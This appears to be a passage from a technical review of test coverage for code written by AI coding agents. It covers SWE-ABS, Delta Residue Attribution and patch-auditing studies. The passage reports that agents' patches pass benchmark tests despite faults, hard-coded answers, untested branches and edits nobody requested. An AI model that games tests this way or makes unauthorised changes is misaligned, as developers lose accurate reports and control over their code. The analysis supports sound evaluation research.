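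In Python, tests missed more than half of nearly every kind of line, including 54.1% of definitions and 58.4% of imports. Most definitions and imports run when a file is loaded, so if tests missed one, they most likely never loaded the file. Roughly half of the Python code that agents added therefore seems to be in files that the tests never loaded.

It is possible to estimate how well tests covered the rest. Suppose that a share $u$ of each kind of line is in files that never loaded, and let $m$ be the miss rate for that kind of line. The miss rate within the loaded files is then

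$$m_{\text{loaded}} = \frac{m - u}{1 - u}$$

Taking the miss rate for definitions, 54.1%, as $u$ gives the last column of this table:

| Kind of line | Missed in Java | Missed in Python | Missed in loaded Python files (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 16.1% | 63.1% | 20% |
| If | 13.3% | 62.5% | 18% |
| Method call | 36.7% | 73.6% | 42% |
| Return | 39.8% | 71.4% | 38% |
| Raising an error | 67.5% | 82.3% | 61% |
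| Try-catch | 86.0% | 81.0% | 59% |

The estimates are close to the Java figures except for try-catch, where the Java sample is tiny. The calculation is rough, since $u$ probably differs between kinds of line and the Java column includes some files that no test reached. But it suggests that most of the gap between the languages comes from whole files that tests never load. Either those parts of the Python projects have no tests, or the tests that load them didn't work when Dipongkor and colleagues ran them. The agent could still have written a test for such a file, but often without existing tests to build on.

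### Which projects the figures describe

Dipongkor and colleagues excluded four of the 14 Java projects and 21 of the 55 Python projects because they couldn't build them or measure their coverage. The remaining Java projects had a median of 29,000 lines of code, compared with 102,000 for those in the full dataset. The remaining Python projects were similar to the full set in size, age and popularity, but they could differ in how well they are tested.

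The Python sample averages 49 pull requests per project, so one busy project with poor tests could move the overall figure noticeably. All the pull requests had been through whatever review their project does, and the results don't apply to those that maintainers rejected. The version of AIDev that Dipongkor and colleagues used dates from 2025, so current agents may test their work differently.

The study includes no human pull requests, which is its most serious limitation for judging agents. Marinescu and colleagues found figures similar to its 27% coverage for developers' patches in Redis and Binutils. Attributing the 27% to agents would require knowing how well the same 34 projects test code written by people.

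### Agents and humans in the same projects

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared agent-supported and human-authored pull requests in Java projects. They collected 114,134 pull requests merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 projects, each with at least ten pull requests from both groups. They classed 18,375 as agent-supported because an agent had left a trace, such as its name on a branch or commit. They counted the other 95,759 as human-authored, though some may involve agents that left no trace.

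Measuring coverage reduced the sample further. Milanese and colleagues could build 150 of the projects automatically. They ran the test suites before and after each pull request that changed test code, and obtained usable results for 3,619 pull requests from 95 projects. A coverage tool recorded which lines each test ran.

Their measure of new-line coverage is essentially patch coverage by the whole suite, including tests that came with the pull request. To compare the groups within projects, they fitted a statistical model whose main part is

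$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = a_r + d_r A + b \log(\text{size})$$

Here $c$ is the expected share of new lines that tests execute, and $A$ is 1 for an agent-supported pull request and 0 for a human-authored one. Each project $r$ has its own baseline $a_r$ and its own difference $d_r$ between the two groups. The size term adjusts for the number of changed lines, because larger pull requests tend to have lower coverage. The average of $d_r$ shows whether agent-supported pull requests have higher or lower coverage than human-authored ones of the same size in the same project.

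In a typical project, the tests ran 51.3% of new lines in agent-supported pull requests and 48.1% in human-authored ones. The 3.2-point difference isn't statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points worse for agents to 8.9 points better. This doesn't show that the groups are equal, but it is evidence against a large average disadvantage for agents.

The average is so uncertain partly because $d_r$ varies widely. Under the model, in a project where tests run 48.1% of people's new lines, they could plausibly run anywhere from 20% to 82% of agents' new lines. Tests run a larger share of agents' new lines than of people's in an estimated 57% of projects. Agents' small average advantage disappears when the model accounts for how much test code each pull request changes, which suggests that any real advantage comes from writing more tests.

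The tests that came with a pull request reached about three quarters of the covered new lines in both groups (77.4% for agents and 75.4% for people). The groups did differ significantly in pull requests that changed only tests, where agents' tests covered 44.5% of the classes they exercised and people's tests covered 55.6%. Only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups, and this isn't patch coverage, because these pull requests add no production code.

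These coverage results all exclude pull requests that don't change tests, and Dipongkor and colleagues found that such pull requests make up about half of agents' code changes. The exclusion probably doesn't hide a weakness specific to agents. Across the full set of 391 projects, Milanese and colleagues estimate that 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests in a typical project change test code, compared with 45.8% of human-authored ones of the same size.

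### How pooling projects can mislead

That 9.2-point gap almost disappears when pull requests from all projects are pooled, with 60.1% of agent-supported and 59.4% of human-authored pull requests changing test code. Agents did more of their work in projects where pull requests change tests less often, which lowered their pooled figure.

Coverage can mislead in the same way. Suppose that agents do slightly better than people in each of two projects, but write most of their code in the poorly tested one:

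| Invented example | Human lines | Covered | Agent lines | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested project | 900 | 80% | 100 | 85% |
| Poorly tested project | 100 | 20% | 900 | 25% |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 | 31% |

Agents lead by 5 points in patch coverage in each project but trail by 43 points when the two projects are pooled. If the workloads were reversed, pooling would instead greatly exaggerate their lead.

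According to Milanese and colleagues, *Test Coverage of Code Changes in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Alves and Teixeira, MSR 2026) found higher diff coverage in Python pull requests written by AI alone than in those written by people, with assertions of broadly similar quality. Both groups came from the same projects, which makes the comparison fairer, but the statistical tests pooled the projects. This may have affected the result, because a project with many AI pull requests and few human ones would count mostly towards the AI average. The study also measured coverage only by the tests that each pull request changed, so lines run only by older tests would count as uncovered.

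Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with AI Agents*, kept projects apart, but had very little data. They selected ten TypeScript projects and could measure coverage in three. For 531 commits that added tests, they compared coverage of the whole project before and after:

| Project | AI commits | Average change in statement coverage | Human commits | Average change in statement coverage |
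|---|---|---|---|---|
| liam | 18 | +0.072 points | 143 | −0.090 points |
| appkit | 28 | +0.030 points | 221 | −0.001 points |
| helper | 13 | 0.000 points | 108 | 0.000 points |

Yoshimoto and colleagues conclude that agents improve coverage as much as human developers or more. However, every change is below a tenth of a percentage point, and the AI side has only 59 commits. In helper, human commits raised branch coverage more than AI commits did, by an average of 0.213 points compared with 0.006. Project coverage also doesn't reliably show whether the new tests run the new lines.

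### Is low coverage a trait of agents or of projects?

Most of this evidence suggests that coverage depends more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Dipongkor and colleagues' Java pull requests with test changes had average coverage of 86.1% once the agents' tests were included. The most comparable figure from Milanese and colleagues is 51.3%. These figures are 35 percentage points apart, although both describe merged Java code that agents helped to write, along with tests. Agents and people working in the same projects differ by only about 3 points.

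Some of the 35-point gap comes from differences in method and the size of the changes. Milanese and colleagues estimate that coverage of people's new lines falls from about 61% in a 10-line pull request to 42% in a 1,000-line one, and Dipongkor and colleagues' Java pull requests added an average of only about ten executable lines. Even so, the share of an agent's lines that tests run seems to depend more on where the agent is working and how large a change it makes than on whether the author is an agent.

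Agents may still leave more code unverified because their pull requests are larger. The median agent-supported pull request in Milanese and colleagues' data changed 93 lines of Java, including tests, while the median human-authored one changed 52. Their model compares pull requests of equal size, so it would match an agent that wrote 100 lines for a 50-line job with people who wrote 100 lines for some other job. The comparison therefore excludes any loss of coverage caused by the extra code, as well as the extra reviewing. If tests run half the lines in either case, the 100-line patch leaves 50 lines unverified, compared with 25 for a 50-line patch.

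Milanese and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for size has this effect. But leaving size out wouldn't settle the matter either, because developers may give agents larger jobs. Separating the two explanations requires an agent's patch and a person's patch for the same job, which SWE-bench-style tasks provide.

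## SWE-ABS: what running the missed lines revealed

Dozens of agents have published patches for the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, so researchers can run new tests on those patches to find faulty ones that passed the original tests. In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues did this for the 30 highest-scoring submissions on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. These submissions contained 11,041 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The score of the top submission, the agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

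A faulty patch can pass either because the tests never run the faulty code or because they run it without detecting the fault. SWE-ABS has a separate stage for each problem, so its results give some idea of how much each contributes.

### Which lines the new tests had to run

A language model, GPT-5, writes the new tests from the issue, the developer patch and the developer's tests, with instructions to cover as many unusual cases as possible. It then reviews its tests and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the developer patch, such as the wording of an error message. SWE-ABS keeps only the tests that the developer patch passes.

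The next step is to find lines that these tests miss. SWE-ABS looks beyond the changed lines by using program slicing, which traces how values move through a program. From each changed line it works backwards to the lines that set the variables used there, and forwards to the lines that use the result. It stays within the same function or class and follows a chain of at most five links. An invented example:

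```python
1  def invoice(prices):
2      net = sum(prices)
3      country = settings.country
4      rate = TAX[country]
5      tax = net * rate
6      if tax > 1000:
7          notify_auditor(tax)
8      return net + tax
```

Suppose the developer changed only line 4. That line uses `country`, which line 3 sets. It sets `rate`, which line 5 uses to compute `tax`, and lines 6 to 8 use `tax`. The slice is therefore lines 3 to 8. It excludes line 2 because line 4 doesn't depend on `net` or affect `net`.

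A test with a small invoice runs everything except line 7. Patch coverage is 100% because line 4 ran, but slice coverage is only 83% (five of six lines). SWE-ABS would show the model line 7 and ask for a test that reaches it.

In the second stage, the model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the benchmark's original tests. If one of them also passes the first stage's tests, the model writes a test that the wrong patch fails and the developer patch passes.

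### What coverage guidance added

Yu and colleagues call a task strengthened if at least one patch that used to pass it now fails. They report results for the initial generated tests alone, then with coverage guidance, then with both stages. The last column below converts percentage points to patches. With 30 submissions of 500 tasks each, one percentage point is 150 patches.

| Generated tests | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in resolve rate | Patches rejected |
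|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 190 | 10.34 points | 1,551 |
| With coverage guidance | 198 | 11.30 points | 1,695 |
| With coverage guidance and wrong patches | 251 | 14.56 points | 2,184 |

Coverage guidance added 8 tasks and 144 rejected patches, about 7% of all rejections. The wrong patches added 53 tasks and 489 rejected patches.

Unrun code may account for more than 7% of the benchmark's weakness, because the initial tests had probably already run many of the lines that the original tests missed. GPT-5 could see the developer patch, so it could write a test for a neglected branch before any coverage tool pointed it out. The table counts rejections by such tests in its first row. The 7% reflects only what coverage guidance added after the initial tests, and Yu and colleagues don't report what share of the originally missed lines was still unrun at that point.

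The 144 is also an imprecise count of faults in those leftover lines. A new test may reach a line but assert too little to expose the fault there, or it may reject a patch because it tries a new input on lines that had already run. If the first row describes the tests before the model loosened them, the gain of 8 tasks is a net figure, because loosening the tests also removed some unfair rejections.

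The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that, once a model has written a broad set of tests, asking it for tests that run the remaining lines around the developer patch exposes far fewer bad patches than asking it for tests that plausible wrong patches fail. One possible reason is that few lines remained. On TDD-Bench Verified, which uses the same tasks, the developers' own tests already ran about 94% of the lines the developers changed.

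However, the existing tests don't run all the code in these tasks. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes an experiment with altered versions of the developer patches for all 500 tasks. In 77% of the tasks, at least one altered version passed every existing test. An analysis of these versions found many conditional branches around the patches that no test input reaches.

Measuring the split directly would require finding the faulty line in each of the 2,184 rejected patches and checking whether the original tests had run it.

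### Lines that only the agent wrote

SWE-ABS measures coverage of the developer patch and the code around it, so its results provide little information about the extra lines that agents add. For example, a test of the faulty express option in the parcel function would have to call `ship_cost(3, express=True)`. The developer's version doesn't accept an `express` argument, so any such test would fail on it. SWE-ABS would discard these tests, and the faulty line would remain untested however many the model wrote.

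SWE-ABS can still catch patches that break old behaviour, such as the rule for days in the `minutes` example, because a correct developer patch would pass a test of that rule.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) starts from the agent's patch instead. An AI auditor looks for "ghost branches" (paths in the agent's code that the benchmark's tests never run) and sorts them by whether the task requires that behaviour. It also looks for hard-coded answers and behaviour the tests run without checking. It then tries to write a test that the agent's patch fails and the reference solution passes. Another model decides whether the task requires what the test checks.

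On three newer benchmarks (DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon), these individual audits rejected 1,265 passing patches. The SWE-ABS tests that Yao and colleagues built for the same tasks caught only 9.9% of those patches. Tests written in advance from a reference solution evidently miss many faults that depend on how an agent solved the task. But Yao and colleagues don't report how many of the faults were in ghost branches, so the share due to unrun code is unknown here too. Their method also can't test the express option, because the reference solution has to pass every test.

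### A line that ran and was still wrong

The Django task django-10973 shows how a fault can escape when the tests run every relevant line. The issue asks for a change to the code that starts PostgreSQL's command-line program. It should start the program with Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the database password in an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. Several agents wrote something like this:

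```python
env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
subprocess.run(args, env=env)
```

The developer patch converts the password to text with `str(passwd)` on the third line. Environment variables have to be text, so without the conversion a password stored as the number 123456 causes an error.

The original test supplies the password `'secret'` and asserts that `PGPASSWORD` equals `'secret'`. With that input, the condition is true and the third line runs, so patch coverage for these four lines is 100%. Branch coverage would add only a test case with no password at all, which wouldn't expose the fault either.

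The test also checks the line's result, but only for a text password. The assertion would fail if an agent left the line out or put the password in the wrong variable. Still, 25 patches without the conversion passed. SWE-ABS rejected them with a test that uses a number as the password.

Another Django task, django-16527, concerns a button that saves a copy of an object as a new one. The button should appear for users with permission to add objects, but an agent's patch also required permission to change them. A test can run that condition with a user who has both permissions and still pass. The test that exposed the mistake used someone who could add objects but not change them.

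Some patches are wrong only because the agent left out a needed change. Two of the SWE-ABS researchers examined 100 rejected patches and classed 35 as incomplete fixes. One of these was meant to make sympy's `Permutation` class work properly with subclasses, which are variants that build on it. The agent corrected part of the code that creates these objects but didn't change a helper function that still created plain `Permutation` objects. Patch coverage counts only lines in the patch, so it can't reveal a change the agent should have made elsewhere.

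### Which rejections are fair

The issue in django-10973, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords. A reviewer could reasonably call the missing conversion a minor weakness rather than a failure to resolve the issue. If so, the strengthened test is too strict, and the 19.78% includes some patches that should have passed.

Yu and colleagues found clearer cases when they inspected their tests by hand. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the developer patch. For one pytest task, they required output of no more than 42 characters, only because the developer had chosen that limit. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches.

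Other evidence suggests that SWE-ABS may still reject some patches unfairly. In the comparison on newer benchmarks, it rejected 248 passing patches, and the individual audits agreed with only 50.4% of those rejections. On SWE-bench Verified, the audits rejected 7.6% of passing patches, far below SWE-ABS's 19.78%. However, those patches came from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may make fewer mistakes, and the audits could also have missed faults.

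The benchmark's original tests can also be too strict. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models judge whether each task's fail-to-pass tests would reject a reasonable fix. Both models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed, which would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions. SWE-ABS removes 83 from the leading submission's total. An agent's true score could therefore be higher or lower than its SWE-ABS score, although the case for stronger tests doesn't depend on the exact figure.

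### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Researchers had studied the gap between running code and checking it long before coding agents existed. They often use mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program, such as reversing a condition, and counts how many of these artificial faults the tests detect. The result depends on two fractions:

$$\frac{\text{faults detected}}{\text{all faults}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{faults in lines that run}}{\text{all faults}}}_{\text{how much the tests run}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{faults detected}}{\text{faults in lines that run}}}_{\text{how well they check it}}$$

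Coverage estimates only the first fraction. If that fraction is zero, the product is also zero, so an uncovered line is certainly untested, but a covered line may be untested too.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) tested how well coverage predicts the share of faults detected, using 31,000 test suites built by drawing tests at random from five large Java programs. Suites with higher coverage tended to detect more artificial faults, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95, where 1 means both measures put the suites in the same order.

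However, larger suites tend to have higher coverage and detect more faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation fell in every project, and in the date library Joda Time it fell to roughly zero. The correlation was generally weakest for the second fraction in the formula, which measures how well the tests check the lines they run. Stricter kinds of coverage, such as branch coverage, hardly changed the results. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but shouldn't be a target.

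A study at the same conference seemed to find the opposite. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath et al., 2014) compared the existing test suites of roughly 200 Java projects. Statement coverage was a good predictor of how well a suite detected artificial faults, and a better one than the more elaborate kinds of coverage the study tried.

Holmes and Gopinath later worked with Chen and other colleagues on an explanation. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), they argue that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading, because developers write tests to exercise particular behaviour rather than to reach a certain number. This raises coverage and the number of tests together, so holding the number fixed hides much of the effect of coverage.

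Chen and colleagues ran a different experiment on 231 real faults in Java programs. They built test suites by adding a test only if it covered something new. On average, these suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites with the same number of tests. But once the tests have run everything they can reach, coverage no longer shows where more tests would help, while artificial faults still do. The best approach was to add tests that increase coverage first and then tests that detect artificial faults, much as SWE-ABS does.

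They also cut down test suites that detected a fault, keeping only enough tests to preserve coverage. The smaller suites ran the same code but were substantially less likely to detect the fault.

The formula also shows why the SWE-ABS figures can't tell us how much unrun code matters in agents' patches. Suppose that faults are spread evenly over the lines and that tests detect 80% of the faults in lines they run. If the tests run 94% of a developer patch, then out of 100 possible faults they miss 6 in unrun lines and about 19 in lines that ran, so unrun code accounts for about a quarter of the missed faults. In the agent's patch with a 10-line fallback that no test triggers, the tests ran 12 of 23 lines. Out of 100 possible faults, they would miss about 48 in unrun lines and 10 in lines that ran, so unrun code would account for more than four fifths of the missed faults.

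## Delta Residue Attribution: executed lines against needed lines

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu of Microsoft argue that coverage metrics, including ExcessCode, conflate "executed by tests" with "required by the task". Their method, Delta Residue Attribution (DRA), removes parts of a patch and checks whether the tests still pass, regardless of which lines the tests execute. They applied it to thousands of agents' patches.

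### Reverting one block at a time

DRA splits a patch into blocks. A block is a group of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and two changes with a single unchanged line between them belong to the same block. A new file is one block. For each block, the evaluator puts the original lines back, leaves the rest of the patch in place and reruns the graded tests. If a test now fails, the block is needed. The share of needed blocks is the patch's necessity:

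$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{blocks whose reversion makes a graded test fail}}{\text{all blocks}}$$

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function, `parse_date`, that raises an error on empty text when it should return `None`. The agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a check on the input's type, a debugging message and a renamed variable. Only reverting the fix makes the test fail, so necessity is 1/4.

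The main figures cover only blocks of code, because an agent's test edits don't affect the grade.

A patch with a single code block always has a necessity of 100%, because reverting that block restores the original code, on which the fail-to-pass tests fail by definition. In the parcel patch, for example, the changed lines are 1 and 3 to 5, and they form one block because only documentation separates them. Necessity is therefore 100%, even though the patch contains an express option that nobody requested and a faulty line that no test runs. Patch coverage is 75%, and the uncovered line is the faulty one.

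### What the reverted blocks showed

Goel and colleagues graded resolved patches that 18 models had written with the same agent, GitHub Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. For comparison, the researchers graded the developers' patches in the same way.

Earlier work judged over-editing by size. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that the median system's successful patches changed about 122% more lines than the developers' patches. Goel and colleagues found a similar ratio, 2.33 to 1, but most of the difference came from tests. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86.

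On SWE-bench Verified, average necessity was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly higher than developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, scored significantly lower. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. By this measure, agents' code contains no more surplus than developers' code, at least on tasks the agents solved.

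On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. DRA also replays the agent's session to find the step in which the agent wrote each block. Of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, only 154 came from steps spent exploring or debugging, and 83% came from steps spent writing the fix.

Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks the researchers could test, 89% changed the program's behaviour. For each block, a language model wrote short scripts, called probes, that call the changed code and print the results, and the researchers ran them with and without the block. The share depends on which model writes the probes. On 388 blocks that two models both examined, one model's probes showed changes in 89% and the other's in 81%.

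### Why a third of developers' blocks look unneeded

Goel and colleagues report that 33% of developers' code blocks are unneeded according to the graded tests, but only 3% are unneeded according to a strengthened check. The 33% figure does not match an average necessity of 0.864, which implies that 13.6% are unneeded.

The difference is in the averaging. Suppose one patch has a single block, which is needed, and another has ten blocks, of which six are unneeded. The average over patches is 30% unneeded (the mean of 0% and 60%), but the pooled figure is 6 out of 11, or 55%. Half of the developers' patches have only one code block and therefore score perfectly, which pulls the average over patches down. The 33% is a pooled figure, 434 blocks out of 1,317, while the 3% is an average over patches. The paper's counts allow a like-for-like comparison:

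| Unneeded code blocks, SWE-bench Verified | Average over patches | All blocks pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, graded tests | 13.6% | 33.0% |
| Developers, strengthened check | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Agents, graded tests | 11.3% | 26.2% |
| Agents, strengthened check | 7.5% | 17.9% |

So the 11% for agents doesn't mean that 11% of all the code blocks they wrote were unneeded. That figure is about 26%.

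The strengthened check uses the probes to look for behaviour that the graded tests miss. It runs them on the program with the full patch, with the patch minus the block, and with the developer's patch. The block counts as needed if removing it changes the output and the full patch gives the same output as the developer's patch.

When the patch being examined is the developer's own, two of those versions are identical, so any block that affects the output automatically counts as needed. 363 of the 432 developer blocks with probes counted as needed this way, which is why the unneeded share falls so far. The drop shows that most of these blocks have some effect that the graded tests don't check, but not that the issue required that effect.

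The check therefore favours developers, because agents' blocks have to match someone else's behaviour. Under this check, agents fall from 2.3 percentage points ahead of developers to 4.5 points behind. When Goel and colleagues counted any change in behaviour as needed for both groups, agents were slightly ahead again, at 0.978 against 0.970. These data can't show whether agents or developers write more surplus code, because the answer depends on the rule used.

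### Why an uncovered line is almost always unneeded

Goel and colleagues didn't measure coverage, but the two measures are logically related. Suppose that no graded test runs any line of a block. Reverting the block then changes only code that the tests never reach, so each test should execute the same steps and give the same result. In symbols, let $N$ be the lines the block added and $O$ the old lines that its reversion puts back. Let $R$ be the lines the tests run with the block in place, and $R'$ the lines they run after the reversion. Then

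$$N \cap R = \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ O \cap R' = \varnothing \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \text{the block is unneeded}$$

as long as the reversion doesn't change how the rest of the program compiles or loads. If one could revert single lines, needed lines would be a subset of covered lines, apart from exceptions, which gives

$$\text{uncovered share} \le \text{unneeded share}$$

When Google runs mutation testing on changed code, its system measures coverage first and plants artificial faults only in covered lines, because faults in uncovered ones "would inevitably survive" (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, 2021).

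*Coverage-Based Debloating for Java Bytecode* (2020) describes a tool that disabled every class and method that a library's tests had never run, and then ran the tests again. Across 241 library versions, 99.59% of about 343,000 tests still passed. In the 211 versions where every test passed, the tool had removed 59% of the methods. Two versions of one library accounted for 1,194 of the 1,405 failures.

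Tests run many lines they don't need. A test may call a function without checking its result, or an edit may change the code's wording without changing its behavior, as with the renamed variable in `parse_date`.

DRA's data include indirect evidence that tests run some unneeded lines. Goel and colleagues planted 237 artificial faults in agents' unneeded code, and the graded tests detected 31.2% of them. A test can hardly detect a fault in a line it never runs, so at least that share of the faults was in covered lines. The rest may have been in uncovered lines or in lines that the tests ran without checking their effects.

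Tests can detect faults in code they don't need. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) gives the example of a Java method that raises an error if it receives too few arguments. Six tests run the method, but all of them supply enough arguments, so deleting the method's contents makes no test fail. However, two of five artificial faults inside the method do make a test fail, because a faulty check can reject valid input.

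Developers' patches suggest the same thing. On TDD-Bench Verified, the developers' tests left about 6% of the average developer patch uncovered, while DRA finds about 14% of blocks unneeded on largely the same tasks. The first figure is a share of lines and the second a share of blocks, but the gap suggests that tests run many of the unneeded blocks.

### When an uncovered line is needed

Reverting a block can restore an old line that does run. Consider an invented function that closes a customer's account:

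```python
def close(account):
    if account.subscribed:
        cancel(account)
    send_invoice(account)
```

In one issue, a function sends a final invoice to everyone who closes an account, though only subscribers should get one. The fix indents the function's last line, which sends the invoice, so that it runs only inside the `if` block for subscribers. The new test closes a non-subscriber's account and asserts that no invoice is sent. If no other test closes a subscriber's account, the changed line never runs and patch coverage is 0%, but reverting the change still makes the test fail because the old line ran for everyone. The test confirms that non-subscribers no longer get an invoice, but it would pass whatever the indented line contained.

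Recording which deleted lines ran in the original code, as the procedure for SWE-bench tasks does, reveals such cases. It also reveals fixes that only delete a faulty line. These fixes have no patch coverage figure, but DRA can show that they were needed.

A line of Python can also have an effect without running. A `yield` anywhere in a function changes what a call to that function returns, even if no test reaches it. Some lines also can't be deleted alone. Deleting only line 5 of the parcel function would leave `if express:` with nothing under it, and the file wouldn't parse. Every test would then fail, so the faulty line would count as needed. DRA mostly avoids this by reverting whole blocks, but it still counted 39 blocks as needed because the code didn't parse without them.

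Coverage tools also miss some of the code that tests use. The Java debloating tool removed some constants and custom exceptions that the tests needed, because the coverage data didn't record their use. It also removed code that tests would have reached if they hadn't stopped at an earlier failure.

The most common complication is probably a block that mixes covered and uncovered lines. The `minutes` patch rewrites the whole function body and forms one block. DRA classifies this block as needed, which is correct for the block as a whole, but four of its 18 executable lines never ran. A block-based necessity score can therefore be higher than patch coverage, although a line-based score cannot, by the inequality above.

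### Four combinations

A changed line can thus be covered or not, and needed by the tests or not:

| | A graded test fails without it | No graded test fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | The corrected rate in the parcel function | A renamed variable in a function that the tests call |
| **Uncovered** | The indented `send_invoice` line | The body of `unflatten`, which no test calls |

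Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, sorted the statements of 27 Java projects in a similar way, by deleting each covered statement and rerunning the tests. Of 66,812 statements, 16,634 were uncovered and 49,456 were covered and required. The other 722, or 1.4% of the covered statements, were "pseudo-tested", meaning the tests ran them but still passed without them. The study has no category for uncovered but required statements because only covered statements were deleted.

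The 1.4% isn't comparable to the much higher unneeded share in agents' patches. Maton and colleagues excluded uncovered code and deleted single statements from whole projects, while DRA reverts blocks of recent changes, whether or not tests cover them.

Reverting one piece at a time can also miss surplus code. Suppose an agent adds a line that imports a logging library and, elsewhere in the file, a line that uses it. Reverting only the import makes the logging line crash, so the import counts as needed, even though the tests would still pass if both lines were reverted.

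Counting needed lines instead of executed lines could make a large difference. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026), in *Where Tests Fall Short*, examined 1,480 covered statements in 30 Java classes. When they deleted statements one at a time, the tests still passed for 5% of them. A tool that kept deleting lines as long as the tests passed removed 39%. One class, full of lines that load text into tables, accounts for more than half of those removals. Without that class, the figures are about 3% and 24%.

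The opposite error can occur when a patch contains two copies of the same safeguard, because either can be removed alone, but not both. This seems rare in agents' patches. When Goel and colleagues removed together all the blocks found unneeded under the strengthened check, 99.8% of the patches still passed that check.

### What each measure costs

Patch coverage takes one test run under a coverage tool, or two if the evaluator also wants to know which deleted lines ran. DRA takes one run per block, plus a control run of the full patch. Luo and colleagues consider such repeated test runs too resource-intensive for large-scale program repair.

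That seems too pessimistic for SWE-bench Verified, since agents' patches averaged 4.5 blocks, of which about 2.3 were code. On DeepSWE the average was 28 blocks of all kinds, so running ten-minute tests once per block, one after another, would take almost five hours per patch. The strengthened check also requires writing probes and running them on three versions of the program.

However, DRA needs no coverage tool, so it works in any language with a test suite and isn't affected when such a tool fails to follow a second process.

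An evaluator who wants both measures should run coverage first, as Google does. If no line of a block ran, and none of the old lines it replaced ran on the original code, the block is almost certainly unneeded and the evaluator can skip reverting it. Coverage also separates unneeded blocks that the tests never reached from those that ran without affecting the result. Within needed blocks, it shows which lines are still untested.

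### Unneeded does not mean unrequested

Both measures depend on the graded tests, so neither can show that an edit was unrequested. For example, Petrović and colleagues describe a function called `view` that copies data into a buffer and returns it. Its tests still pass if someone deletes the copying line, although users need that data.

Such cases are common in ordinary code. Maton and colleagues investigated why 92 statements were pseudo-tested and found that, for 70 of them, no assertion checked what the statement did. Those 70 statements probably need better tests rather than removal.

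The probes show how agents' unneeded blocks compare with what the developers did:

| Effect of the block, by the probes | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the behaviour into line with the developer's patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Changes behaviour that the developer's patch left alone | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Changes behaviour, with a mixed result or a match to neither | 302 | 8.5% |
| No effect found | 408 | 11.5% |

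More than a third of the blocks that look unneeded therefore do something the developer also did, so the task probably called for them. The 44.6% are better candidates for over-editing. But the developer's patch is only one solution to the issue, and an agent may have handled a case the developer overlooked.

Goel and colleagues found that 57% of the unneeded blocks were in functions the developer had also changed, and the other 43% were outside those functions.

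Deleting code because the tests still pass without it is risky for the same reason. In another experiment, on 2,495 patches, Goel and colleagues removed any code block if both the agent's own tests and the pass-to-pass tests still passed without it. Of the 863 blocks removed, only 46.3% were unneeded under the strengthened check, and 10.9% of the patches no longer resolved their tasks. Most of the wrongly removed blocks implemented behaviour that neither set of tests exercised.

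Tests can also depend on code that nobody requested, such as the import for the logging line or the express option in the parcel patch. The express option counts as needed because it shares a block with the fix.

To decide whether an edit was requested, someone has to read the request. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does this for conversations between developers and agents. Under its instructions, the auditor classifies each developer message as a question or a request, then looks for changes the developer didn't authorise. If a developer asks "Why is this slow?", the agent should explain the cause. Rewriting the function to make it faster is unauthorised, even if the tests run every line of the new version.

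## Metrics-in-the-loop: what agents do when shown their uncovered lines

The measurements in the previous sections were all taken after the agent had finished. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave agents a list of their uncovered changed lines while they were still working and asked them to reduce the number to zero.

After each turn in which an agent changed code, a tool reran the agent's own tests. For each function the agent had just changed, the tool counted the added or edited lines that no test ran, and the agent received the counts before its next step. In one run, the first message listed eight uncovered lines in the function `raw_to_der_signature` and noted that no test loaded the file.

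A message after every turn might change an agent's behaviour whatever it contains, so the experiment had five arms:

| Arm | Message after a turn that changed code |
|---|---|
| No message | None |
| Reminder | General advice on writing readable, testable code |
| Coverage | The same advice, plus the uncovered lines |
| Complexity | The same advice, plus the functions that are too complex |
| Both | The same advice, plus both lists |

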